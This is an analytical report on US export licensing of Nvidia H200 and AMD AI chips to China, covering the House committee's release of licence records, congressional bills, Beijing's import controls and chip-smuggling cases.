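| President | The president | 5 to appeal |

Together, the limits give the departments 90 days to settle a case or send it to the president. But the clock can stop, for example when the applicant agrees to a delay or US officials check a buyer abroad. Nvidia says that review and licensing for the H200 took more than half a year, so either the clock stopped for long periods or the company is counting several rounds of applications.

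Commerce has an advantage at the first committee because its official is the chair, who can approve a sale even if the other three departments object. Only a senior official, normally one confirmed by the Senate, can appeal, so a department has to care enough about a case to involve its political leaders. For the H200, those leaders knew that President Trump had already told Xi Jinping the sales could go ahead. They could still argue about a particular buyer, quantity or condition, but had little chance of winning an appeal against selling the chip at all.

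### Approval, return and denial

When BIS approves a sensitive sale, it usually attaches conditions, such as limits on who may use the product. It can later suspend or revoke the licence without notice. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS revoked eight licences related to the Chinese company Huawei in the first half of 2024.

BIS can also return an application without approving or denying it, typically because documents are missing or the sale needs no licence. The company can then apply again. If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the company its reasons and allows 20 days for a reply. The company can appeal against a final denial to the under secretary who heads BIS.

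Approval rates depend heavily on whether one counts applications or their value. Between 2018 and 2023, BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on its Entity List. These made up 67% of the applications but only 38% of their total value, because the applications that BIS denied, revoked or returned were much larger on average. For the H200, the number of chips is a better measure than the number of licences.

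### The records of May 2026

The public rarely sees these decisions because section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security does give information about them to the leaders of the responsible congressional committees on request (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document*, 2023). The law lets a committee publish that information if the committee decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee used that power on 19 November 2026 to release records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications.

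By 11 May 2026, companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The approvals covered 579,868 chips from Nvidia and 300,000 from AMD. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports 21 applications. The records marked the shipments as "approved, not shipped", so they show what BIS was willing to allow but not how the chips were used.

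The committee highlighted four buyers, all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million chips, since some applications are still under review at any given time and BIS can approve fewer chips than a company requests. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon nevertheless took the one-in-four rate as a sign that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Rasgon also called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That may be true for Nvidia's shareholders, but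 the approved quantity is large compared with China's own chip production.

A low approval rate is also weak evidence of careful review, because companies can ask for more than they expect to get. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS "seemed to approve licenses for advanced chips to China with little scrutiny". The quantities alone can't show whether he is right, and it would help more to know which buyers BIS rejected and why.

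Alibaba's 75,000 chips equal the limit per Chinese company that officials had reportedly considered, and Tencent's 150,000 are double that. BIS may have used that limit and counted some of Tencent's subsidiaries separately. If so, the limit did little to restrict how much computing power one corporate group could obtain.

AMD's share is harder to explain. BIS approved 300,000 MI325Xs, but CNAS's estimate of the 50% cap included only about 40,000 H200 equivalents from AMD, or roughly 30,000 MI325Xs. To export 300,000 within the cap, AMD would have needed to ship 600,000 to American users. Even at $10,000 each, those would have brought in $6 billion, more than the roughly $5 billion AMD earned from all its AI accelerators in 2024.

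BIS may have approved AMD's full quantity on condition that actual exports stayed within the cap. If not, it probably let AMD exceed the cap or applied the cap to each licence separately. In all three cases, the close match between total approvals and the CNAS estimate looks like a coincidence.

BIS kept approving buyers after May. Ferreira (2026), in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*, reports that BIS had approved the telecoms company ZTE by July. Shepardson and Freifeld report for Reuters that the buyer was a unit of ZTE and that two other Chinese firms were also among the latest approved. ZTE's record should have prompted particular care, because the company pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American equipment to Iran.

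### What the Pentagon's list means

The 1260H list is named after the section of the 2021 defence authorisation act in which Congress told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The definition covers companies that China's armed forces own or control and those that contribute to its defence industry through military-civil fusion, so a company can qualify even if most of its customers are consumers. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, called its listing a mistake.

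A listing mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchases. The department has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and from 30 June 2027 the ban will extend to buying their products through other suppliers. A listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop Americans from buying its shares. It also does not create a licence requirement or prevent BIS from granting a licence.

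The Entity List has much more effect on exports. Shepardson and Freifeld explain that American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a company on the list, and that BIS is likely to refuse one. The January 2026 rule relies on the Entity List to exclude buyers, so its protection depends on BIS keeping the list up to date.

In July 2026, Meeks complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the department was holding back more than 100 additions, including DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, replied that enforcing the existing list was important. Enforcement is important, but it cannot stop a sale to a company that BIS has left off the list.

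Former US official Chris McGuire said Chinese military companies had received over 30% of the chips, which he called "astonishing". The four buyers in the table account for 31% of the approvals, but the records do not show that they had received any chips by May. Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law, notes that some recipients were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, and its approvals alone make up 17% of the total. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD later, but Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that it had already concluded that all three belonged on the list. In February 2026 the Federal Register posted a version that named them, which the Pentagon soon withdrew. Since the Defense Department is one of the reviewing departments, BIS could have learned of its concerns before approving the sales.

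The case for still selling to these companies is that the list covers broad links to the defence industry and does not show that a particular data centre will do military work. Excluding every listed company would also shut out some of China's largest buyers of AI chips and turn a purchasing rule into an export ban, which Congress did not enact.

When one department has found that a company supports China's military, another should need a specific reason to approve the sale of 150,000 AI chips to it, for example that the chips will go to a data centre that serves only consumer products and that outsiders can inspect. BIS has not published any such reasoning. Its spokesperson said that the January rule imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, and that the records showed BIS had been open with Congress about both approvals and rejections.

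### The companies that would install the chips

The committee's most serious allegation concerns two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Nvidia named in its applications. The firms were to help deliver and install H200s for Chinese buyers. Such a firm can handle thousands of chips before they reach the data centre named on the licence, so it could send some of them elsewhere.

The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called both firms fake and described them as suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that they had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm replied to questions from CNBC.

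Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, confirmed that Chinese customers had asked the company to use the two firms, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). When members asked about the smuggling reports, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It does matter under the January rule, because a military laboratory in Beijing is a forbidden user even if the H200s it obtains never leave China.

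These reports are a good reason to investigate the firms, but they don't prove that either one smuggled H200s. A small installer may have little need for an office, and the approved chips had not shipped when BIS compiled the records. Mast said "If BIS approved" the sales, which suggests he did not know whether it had.

The applications should have helped reviewers decide which sales to check, but the committee says that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low". It does not help BIS if an unknown installer with reported links to sanctioned companies gets the same rating as an established one.

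In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, Nvidia said that its "limited shipments" of H200s were legal and authorised, and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The statement did not address the two firms. AMD said that it complies with US export controls and has "rigorous processes" to ensure this.

### Pressure from the head of BIS

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

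Kessler does not appear to have answered the report publicly. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC on 19 November that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". That does not contradict the allegation, because Commerce can consult the other departments and then overrule them.

Overruling the objecting departments is not necessarily improper, since the procedure lets Commerce decide at the first committee. It would be much more serious if BIS had issued licences before those departments could appeal, but whether it did is unclear from the published accounts. "Recent months" may mean the summer and autumn, in which case the pressure would have come too late to explain the approvals recorded by May.

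Teter said that in early 2026 Kessler sent him the proposed security conditions for H200 sales, and that he shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu. According to Teter, the companies suggested edits, and he combined their views and presented them, at Kessler's request, on a call with several US agencies. The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026) says the disclosure raised concerns about Chinese influence on US policy.

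The committee's Republican majority says that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, but its summary supports only the claim that they commented on a draft. It does not show that BIS accepted their edits. Regulators often consult the businesses that must follow a rule, but these buyers were also the companies whose conduct the conditions were meant to control. Kessler could have taken written comments from Nvidia and kept its lawyer off the call between agencies.

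### A veto for Congress

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would let Congress see chip sales to China and other adversaries before the licences take effect. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to review and potentially block each sale, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

The bill borrows from the system for major arms sales, Bloomberg Government reports. Under that system, Congress blocks a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The two committees could not constitutionally block a licence by themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

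Blocking a sale that the president supports would therefore normally take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The bill's main benefit would be to inform Congress earlier. Under it, members could have asked about Tencent or the two installers before BIS issued the licences, and BIS would have had to prepare answers.

The administration's objection concerns both who should make such decisions and the sales themselves. It argues that the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that sales discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger called that idea a "fantasy", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s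 greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*.

Review by Congress would also slow ordinary sales and might reveal commercial plans to competitors. But an extra 30 days is short compared with the half-year that Nvidia describes, and ECRA already has rules for confidential information. The burden would be greater for small sales of weaker chips, which the original draft included by covering everything at least as capable as the H20.

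Members approved the bill in committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, with one voting present (Roll Call, 2026). In February Mast said, "We want to get to the point of no Chinese military end-users" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair*, 2026). In June he filed an amendment on integrated circuits with the House Rules Committee (2026), which decides what amendments the House may debate. The amendment refers to the same two oversight committees, so he may have been trying to attach similar controls to another bill.

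The AI OVERWATCH Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, were still urging Congress to pass export-control legislation by the end of the year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must start again.

### First refusal for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act would make a chipmaker offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The seller would have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and that the export would not delay any. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final law that December.

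Supporters of the bill, which would give American buyers a right of first refusal, argue that American startups and universities should not wait for chips while Chinese companies receive them. Nvidia replies that its sales to China do not deprive American customers, and that the bill would solve a problem that does not exist. Both arguments depend on supply. When chips are plentiful, the requirement would cost Nvidia very little. During a shortage, some American company will almost always want the chips, so the bill could amount to a ban on sales to China.

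As a law, the GAIN AI Act would be harder for the administration to weaken than the similar supply certification in BIS's January rule. But the bill would not help reviewers judge Chinese buyers. If no American customer wanted a batch of H200s, the bill would not block its sale to a company on the 1260H list.

The GAIN AI Act does not appear to have passed separately since then. A third proposal, the BIS STRENGTH Act, would give BIS more staff. This might improve decisions even if no other rule changed, because staff have to check the buyers, installers and remote users named in each application.

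### After the records came out

The administration did not restrict H200 sales further in response to the release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". The government does not appear to have suspended the existing licences either. If they remain valid, Nvidia could resume its halted shipments without another review in Washington.

However, Commerce has lost some control over policy. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November 2026 rule on rented computing. Bessent had also said he was frustrated by Commerce's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company under investigation for possible diversion.

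Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in November but was running the company again by December, answered questions from Congress under oath on 1 December. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he said that he would defer to the government on military uses of Nvidia's technology and that Teter was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. If he leaves military questions to the government, the departments cannot rely on Nvidia's description of a buyer instead of investigating for themselves.

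Teter gave his interview the next day, and Huang submitted testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, whose members can ask why his department approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list.

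## Getting permission from Beijing

A US licence lets Nvidia send chips to a Chinese buyer, but the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to import them. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips by 11 May 2026 but had recorded none of them as shipped. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead later said sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised the imports, according to Inquisitr.

Several Chinese government bodies have a say in these sales. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data security. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, decides on purchases of foreign AI chips. Customs officers can stop a shipment at the border, and the market regulator enforces competition law.

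| Date | Body | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CAC | Summoned Nvidia over the H20 | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Not named | Sent firms notices against using the H20 | Unnamed sources |
| September 2025 | Market regulator | Found provisionally that Nvidia had broken competition law | Official statement |
| September 2025 | CAC | Told firms to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Unnamed sources |
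| Autumn 2025 | Customs | Stepped up checks on chip shipments | Unnamed sources |
| November 2025 | Not named | Required domestic AI chips in state-funded data centres | Unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | Customs | Told agents that the H200 was not permitted | Unnamed sources |
| January 2026 | Not named | Approved over 400,000 H200s for three firms | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | Not named | Told leading AI firms they could buy some H200s | Unnamed sources |
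| August 2026 | NDRC | Approved H200 purchases one at a time | Unnamed sources |

Only two of these ten measures are based on an official statement. The others are probably real, because several news organisations reported similar steps and Nvidia's tiny H20 sales are consistent with those reports. The exact wording of the guidance and the penalty for ignoring it are not public.

China does not appear to have published any rule that bans the H20 or the H200. Unwritten guidance is convenient for a government that may change its mind, because there is nothing to repeal. It is also harder to challenge at the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid import quotas. The United States restricted the H20 through a private letter, which Nvidia disclosed to its shareholders within days, but Chinese companies rarely disclose calls from regulators.

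### The security allegations against the H20

The CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US administration said H20 sales could resume. It told the company to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", Fortune (2025) reports. A backdoor is a hidden way to enter or control a device.

The Cyberspace Administration of China gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia over the H20 chip: US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from the newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the regulator's statement.

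Neither ground shows that the H20 contains such a feature. The lawmakers had proposed a bill that Congress had not passed, and the experts' remarks were about what Nvidia could build. The CAC published no technical evidence with its statement. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

The Chinese government still had some reason to worry. A week before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to make sure they were not in "countries of concern". *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, cites experts who called the summons consistent with global practice.

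A summons has little legal force. Under the three laws the CAC cited, officials can summon a company and require it to deal with a security risk, but the summons is not itself a penalty. Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and announced in May that Micron had failed it. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC does not appear to have opened a formal review of Nvidia.

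### From advice to customs checks

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. The notices most strongly discouraged using the chips for government or national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

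Remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have increased Beijing's opposition to H20 purchases. He said in July that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and that regulators had responded by discouraging purchases of the chip.

The next step was closer to a ban. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands. That same week the market regulator announced a provisional finding that Nvidia had broken competition law and the terms of its 2020 takeover of Mellanox, a networking company. Those terms require Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, even though the CAC was telling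 some of them not to buy.

Customs officers then began strict checks at major ports, the Financial Times reported in October. They first looked for the H20 and RTX Pro 6000D, but later widened the search to smuggled chips that the United States did not allow China to have. The wider search in effect helped to enforce American export controls.

In November Reuters reported an order that applied only to state-funded data centres. New ones had to use domestic AI chips, and those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

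### The H200 at the border

President Trump's approval of the H200 in December 2025 gave Beijing a harder choice, because the chip is much more powerful than the H20. In early January, Bloomberg's sources expected China to allow purchases for commercial use with conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims*. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 H200s.

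*China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026) reports that customs officers told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted. About two weeks later, the government partly reversed itself. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s in total, while other companies joined a queue.

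That averages over 133,000 chips per company, more than the 75,000 each could reportedly buy under its US licence. A company can import only the smaller of the two amounts, so in January the American limit looked tighter. But the Chinese approvals were conditional and led to no deliveries for months.

A meeting between President Trump and President Xi in May 2026 did not quickly bring Nvidia's H200 chips into China. By then Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Lutnick said that month that China's central government was blocking the purchases to steer investment towards Chinese industry.

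### Small deliveries in the summer

The first clear sign of a change came in July. According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s. Each company had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might be below 200,000.

On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he also called the quantity "trivial". Kessler gave no number, and he had reason to stress how few chips had left because he was defending his licensing decisions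 to critics in Congress. But he was speaking on the record and had access to the licensing data, so his statement is better evidence than most of what is known about Chinese imports.

Five weeks later the Financial Times reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". A few other companies expected similar amounts. The report is compatible with Kessler's testimony if most of the chips arrived after mid-July.

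Goel (2026), in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*, reports that Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers they could again order products containing the H200, but that each purchase still needed NDRC approval. Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock at the time, mainly for Chinese customers, so the two deliveries equalled about 4% of that stock.

Imports probably grew after August. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would pay for nearly 90,000 H200s at the $27,000 price reported in late 2025. A handful of deliveries of 10,000 each would not add up to that many, so other buyers, distributors or sites in Hong Kong may have taken the rest.

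### Outside the mainland but still in China

The reports from August seem to conflict with the US rules. James (2026), in the Tom's Hardware analysis *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, says that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of these must stay outside the mainland. But under the January 2026 rule, BIS applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies' sites abroad. If "outside the mainland" meant Singapore or Malaysia, Beijing would be sending the chips to places where Washington would probably refuse to license them.

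The explanation is Hong Kong, where Chinese regulators were directing buyers, according to an earlier Tom's Hardware report, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Hong Kong has its own customs border, so a chip can enter it without entering the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an application to export an H200 there can qualify for case-by-case review, just like one for Shanghai. Kessler's testimony fits this reading, since he counted shipments to the mainland and Hong Kong together.

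The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* suggests that a Hong Kong data centre would open a loophole that BIS tried to close on 31 May, when it restated the licence requirement for Chinese companies' operations abroad. But a shipment to Hong Kong already needed a licence because of its destination, and these buyers had licences. If a licence named a mainland site or company, however, the buyer might need BIS to amend it before the chips could go to a Hong Kong subsidiary.

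The 100,000 figure, which other outlets repeated from the Financial Times, is harder to explain. Earlier reports gave a cap of 75,000 per approved customer, and The Next Web found no source that documented an increase. Licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November support the lower figure for Alibaba, which had approval for exactly 75,000 chips. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000, so 100,000 was not that group's ceiling either.

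The roughly ten companies also could not all have had 100,000 chips each by 11 May, because that would come to a million, more than BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together. BIS may have granted larger licences later, or the newspaper's sources may have been giving a rough figure. The discrepancy matters little for the claim about Hong Kong, because if a company can bring only 10,000 chips into the mainland, most of its allowance must stay outside whether the total is 75,000, 100,000 or 150,000.

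It is unclear how many chips went to Hong Kong, which is short of data-centre space and electricity. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a company that took 75,000 chips and put 65,000 of them in Hong Kong would need more than 80 megawatts there, not counting cooling. According to The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*, one person told the Financial Times that buyers were "in a dilemma" because everyone needed the chips but could hardly find ways to use them in Hong Kong.

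### Why Beijing restricted the chips

Beijing's desire to protect demand for domestic chips explains most of its decisions. Officials discouraged purchases of the H20 when Huawei and other Chinese companies were developing chips that could compete with it. They made exceptions for the H200, which Chinese chips still trailed by a wide margin in January 2026, according to The Standard. Beijing had also discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they could import foreign ones. In June it drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres, The Next Web reports. Lutnick gave the same explanation, although he had an interest in blaming Beijing for the failure of sales his department had approved.

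Engineers in Shenzhen can use an H200 in Hong Kong over a network link, so it can replace a Huawei chip almost as well as one in Shenzhen could. The policy of sending chips to Hong Kong therefore helps Chinese chip makers mainly because the city has room for so few H200s.

China's government plausibly kept American chips out of government work, where the August 2025 notices were strictest, because it feared hidden controls. That July, the Ministry of State Security had warned about backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. But this fear is hard to reconcile with the deliveries of 2026. If the government had believed that Nvidia's chips were being used to spy on their users, it probably would not have let Tencent, which runs the country's main messaging app, install 10,000 of them.

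Chinese officials could also worry about supply without believing in a hidden switch. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, a newsletter article from August 2025, describes them as wary of US control over the country's supply of high-end chips. Washington's reversals on the H20 that year gave them good reason for concern. This concern is hard to separate from protectionism because it also supports buying domestic chips.

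The evidence that Beijing was bargaining over trade is mostly timing. Chen (2025), in *For Nvidia*, points out that the CAC's summons came days after US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm. The market regulator announced its finding in September while the two sides were meeting in Madrid. Pressure on a large American company can be useful in such talks. But if bargaining had been the main motive, the Trump-Xi meeting in May 2026 would have been a natural time to let the H200 in, yet the deliveries that followed were late and small. China's commerce ministry also denied that the United States had lifted the H20 ban at its request.

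The shortage of computing power explains the exceptions. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. Goel reports that Chinese AI companies were increasingly using domestic chips to run finished models, but most still relied on Nvidia for training. Letting the leading developers buy small batches of Nvidia chips would help with training without giving Nvidia back the rest of the market.

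### Buyers, planners and chip makers

Chinese AI companies have the most to gain from imports. They compete with American developers now, and their engineers have years of experience with Nvidia's software. A company that moves a training run to domestic chips has to rewrite and test much of its code, and may lose months if the new system is unreliable. Chinese companies ordered about two million H200s, which shows how reluctant they were to give up American chips.

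Planners at the NDRC have to think about the whole industry over a longer period. If ByteDance buys domestic chips, its own work is delayed, but every Chinese company benefits when the chip maker uses the revenue and bug reports to improve its next product. Each AI company would therefore prefer that its competitors buy the domestic chips. Approving purchases one at a time lets the NDRC spread the delays among companies, and requiring a company to state its reasons helps officials judge which imports could be replaced.

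Chinese chip makers want the orders that go to Nvidia, but they lose sales to imports only if they have chips to sell. While Chinese factories cannot meet demand, a company that buys an Nvidia H200 may have had no domestic alternative. The damage is greater over time, because developers who keep using Nvidia's software are harder to win over when domestic supply grows.

The AI companies could also rent computing power in data centres abroad. Those chips never crossed China's border, so they needed no import approval from the NDRC. Until November 2026, renting did not normally need a US licence either.

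## Keeping licensed chips and rented computing from barred users

A licence for H200s specifies the buyer and the permitted use, and US officials then have to find out whether the chips stay with that buyer. A company in Shanghai would break US law by reselling its H200s to a military laboratory, as would a trader who sent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China without a licence. But until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre legally.

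Most of the public evidence concerns smuggling. Licensed H200s began to arrive in quantity only in the summer of 2026, and no public case appears to involve their resale.

### What prosecutors have charged

The US Justice Department has brought several cases over Nvidia chips since August 2025. The table gives the stage each case had reached on the date shown, and some may have progressed since.

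| Defendants | Charges | Quantity | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people behind ALX Solutions, California | Exporting AI chips without a licence | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars (alleged) | Arrested, August 2025 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Texas | Smuggling and unlawful exports | H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million (admitted) | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Four people in Florida, Alabama and California | Conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped (alleged) | Indicted, November 2025 |
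| Two men in an investigation related to Hsu's | Conspiracy to export or smuggle chips | No separate figure | Charged, December 2025 |
| Three people linked to Super Micro Computer | Conspiracy to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States | Servers worth at least $510 million (alleged) | Indicted, March 2026 |

Hsu's case is the best established of these because he pleaded guilty. The $160 million in his case includes chips that he tried to export but that never left the country. That sum would buy about 5,900 H200s at $27,000 each.

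The Super Micro case is much larger. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, and others, but not the company itself. They allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At roughly $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $510 million worth of servers would contain about 10,000 chips.

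In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines. The government put the transactions at about $390 million. Singapore does not directly enforce American export rules, so its prosecutors must rely on local law.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that split off from a Chinese gaming business in 2023. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang of Megaspeed helped arrange $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline on the page of The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links her to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. The two figures may measure different things, and neither is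 an official finding.

The accusations against Megaspeed also differ. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access. If Megaspeed sent controlled chips to China without a licence, it broke the law. If it only rented them out from Singapore or Malaysia, it probably broke no US export rule before November 2026. But if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, every delivery of advanced chips to Megaspeed since November 2023 needed a licence, wherever the chips were kept.

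The US Commerce Department and the Singapore police were investigating Megaspeed by October 2025. Neither country appears to have charged the company or Alice Huang with an offence, and the company has said it complies with the law.

Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiries had found no sign of diversion by Megaspeed. Because Nvidia was the seller, that assurance deserves less weight than an independent inspection would.

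### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

The Washington think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS worked largely from reported cases and had to assume how many deals went unreported. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of chips had been smuggled in over three months.

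The research firm SemiAnalysis gives the highest figure for restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026). A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s, or fewer of the newer Blackwell chips, which draw more power. Either way, the total would be many times the number of licensed H200s that Nvidia delivered in 2026.

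The firm bases part of its case on public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports as exports to China.

That ratio shows that many servers travel through other countries, but not that the trade is illegal, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. The average value per unit is better evidence. According to Nanos and colleagues, the figures for Indonesia and Malaysia imply $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, many times the price of an ordinary server. Licensed H200s should not account for these values, because they must be shipped from the United States.

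SemiAnalysis puts the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips, which is above the CNAS median for 2024 but within its range. SemiAnalysis sells data on the chip industry, so it benefits from a striking result. But anyone can check the customs figures, and its 2026 estimate is easier to defend than the 1.5-gigawatt figure, which also depends on private sources.

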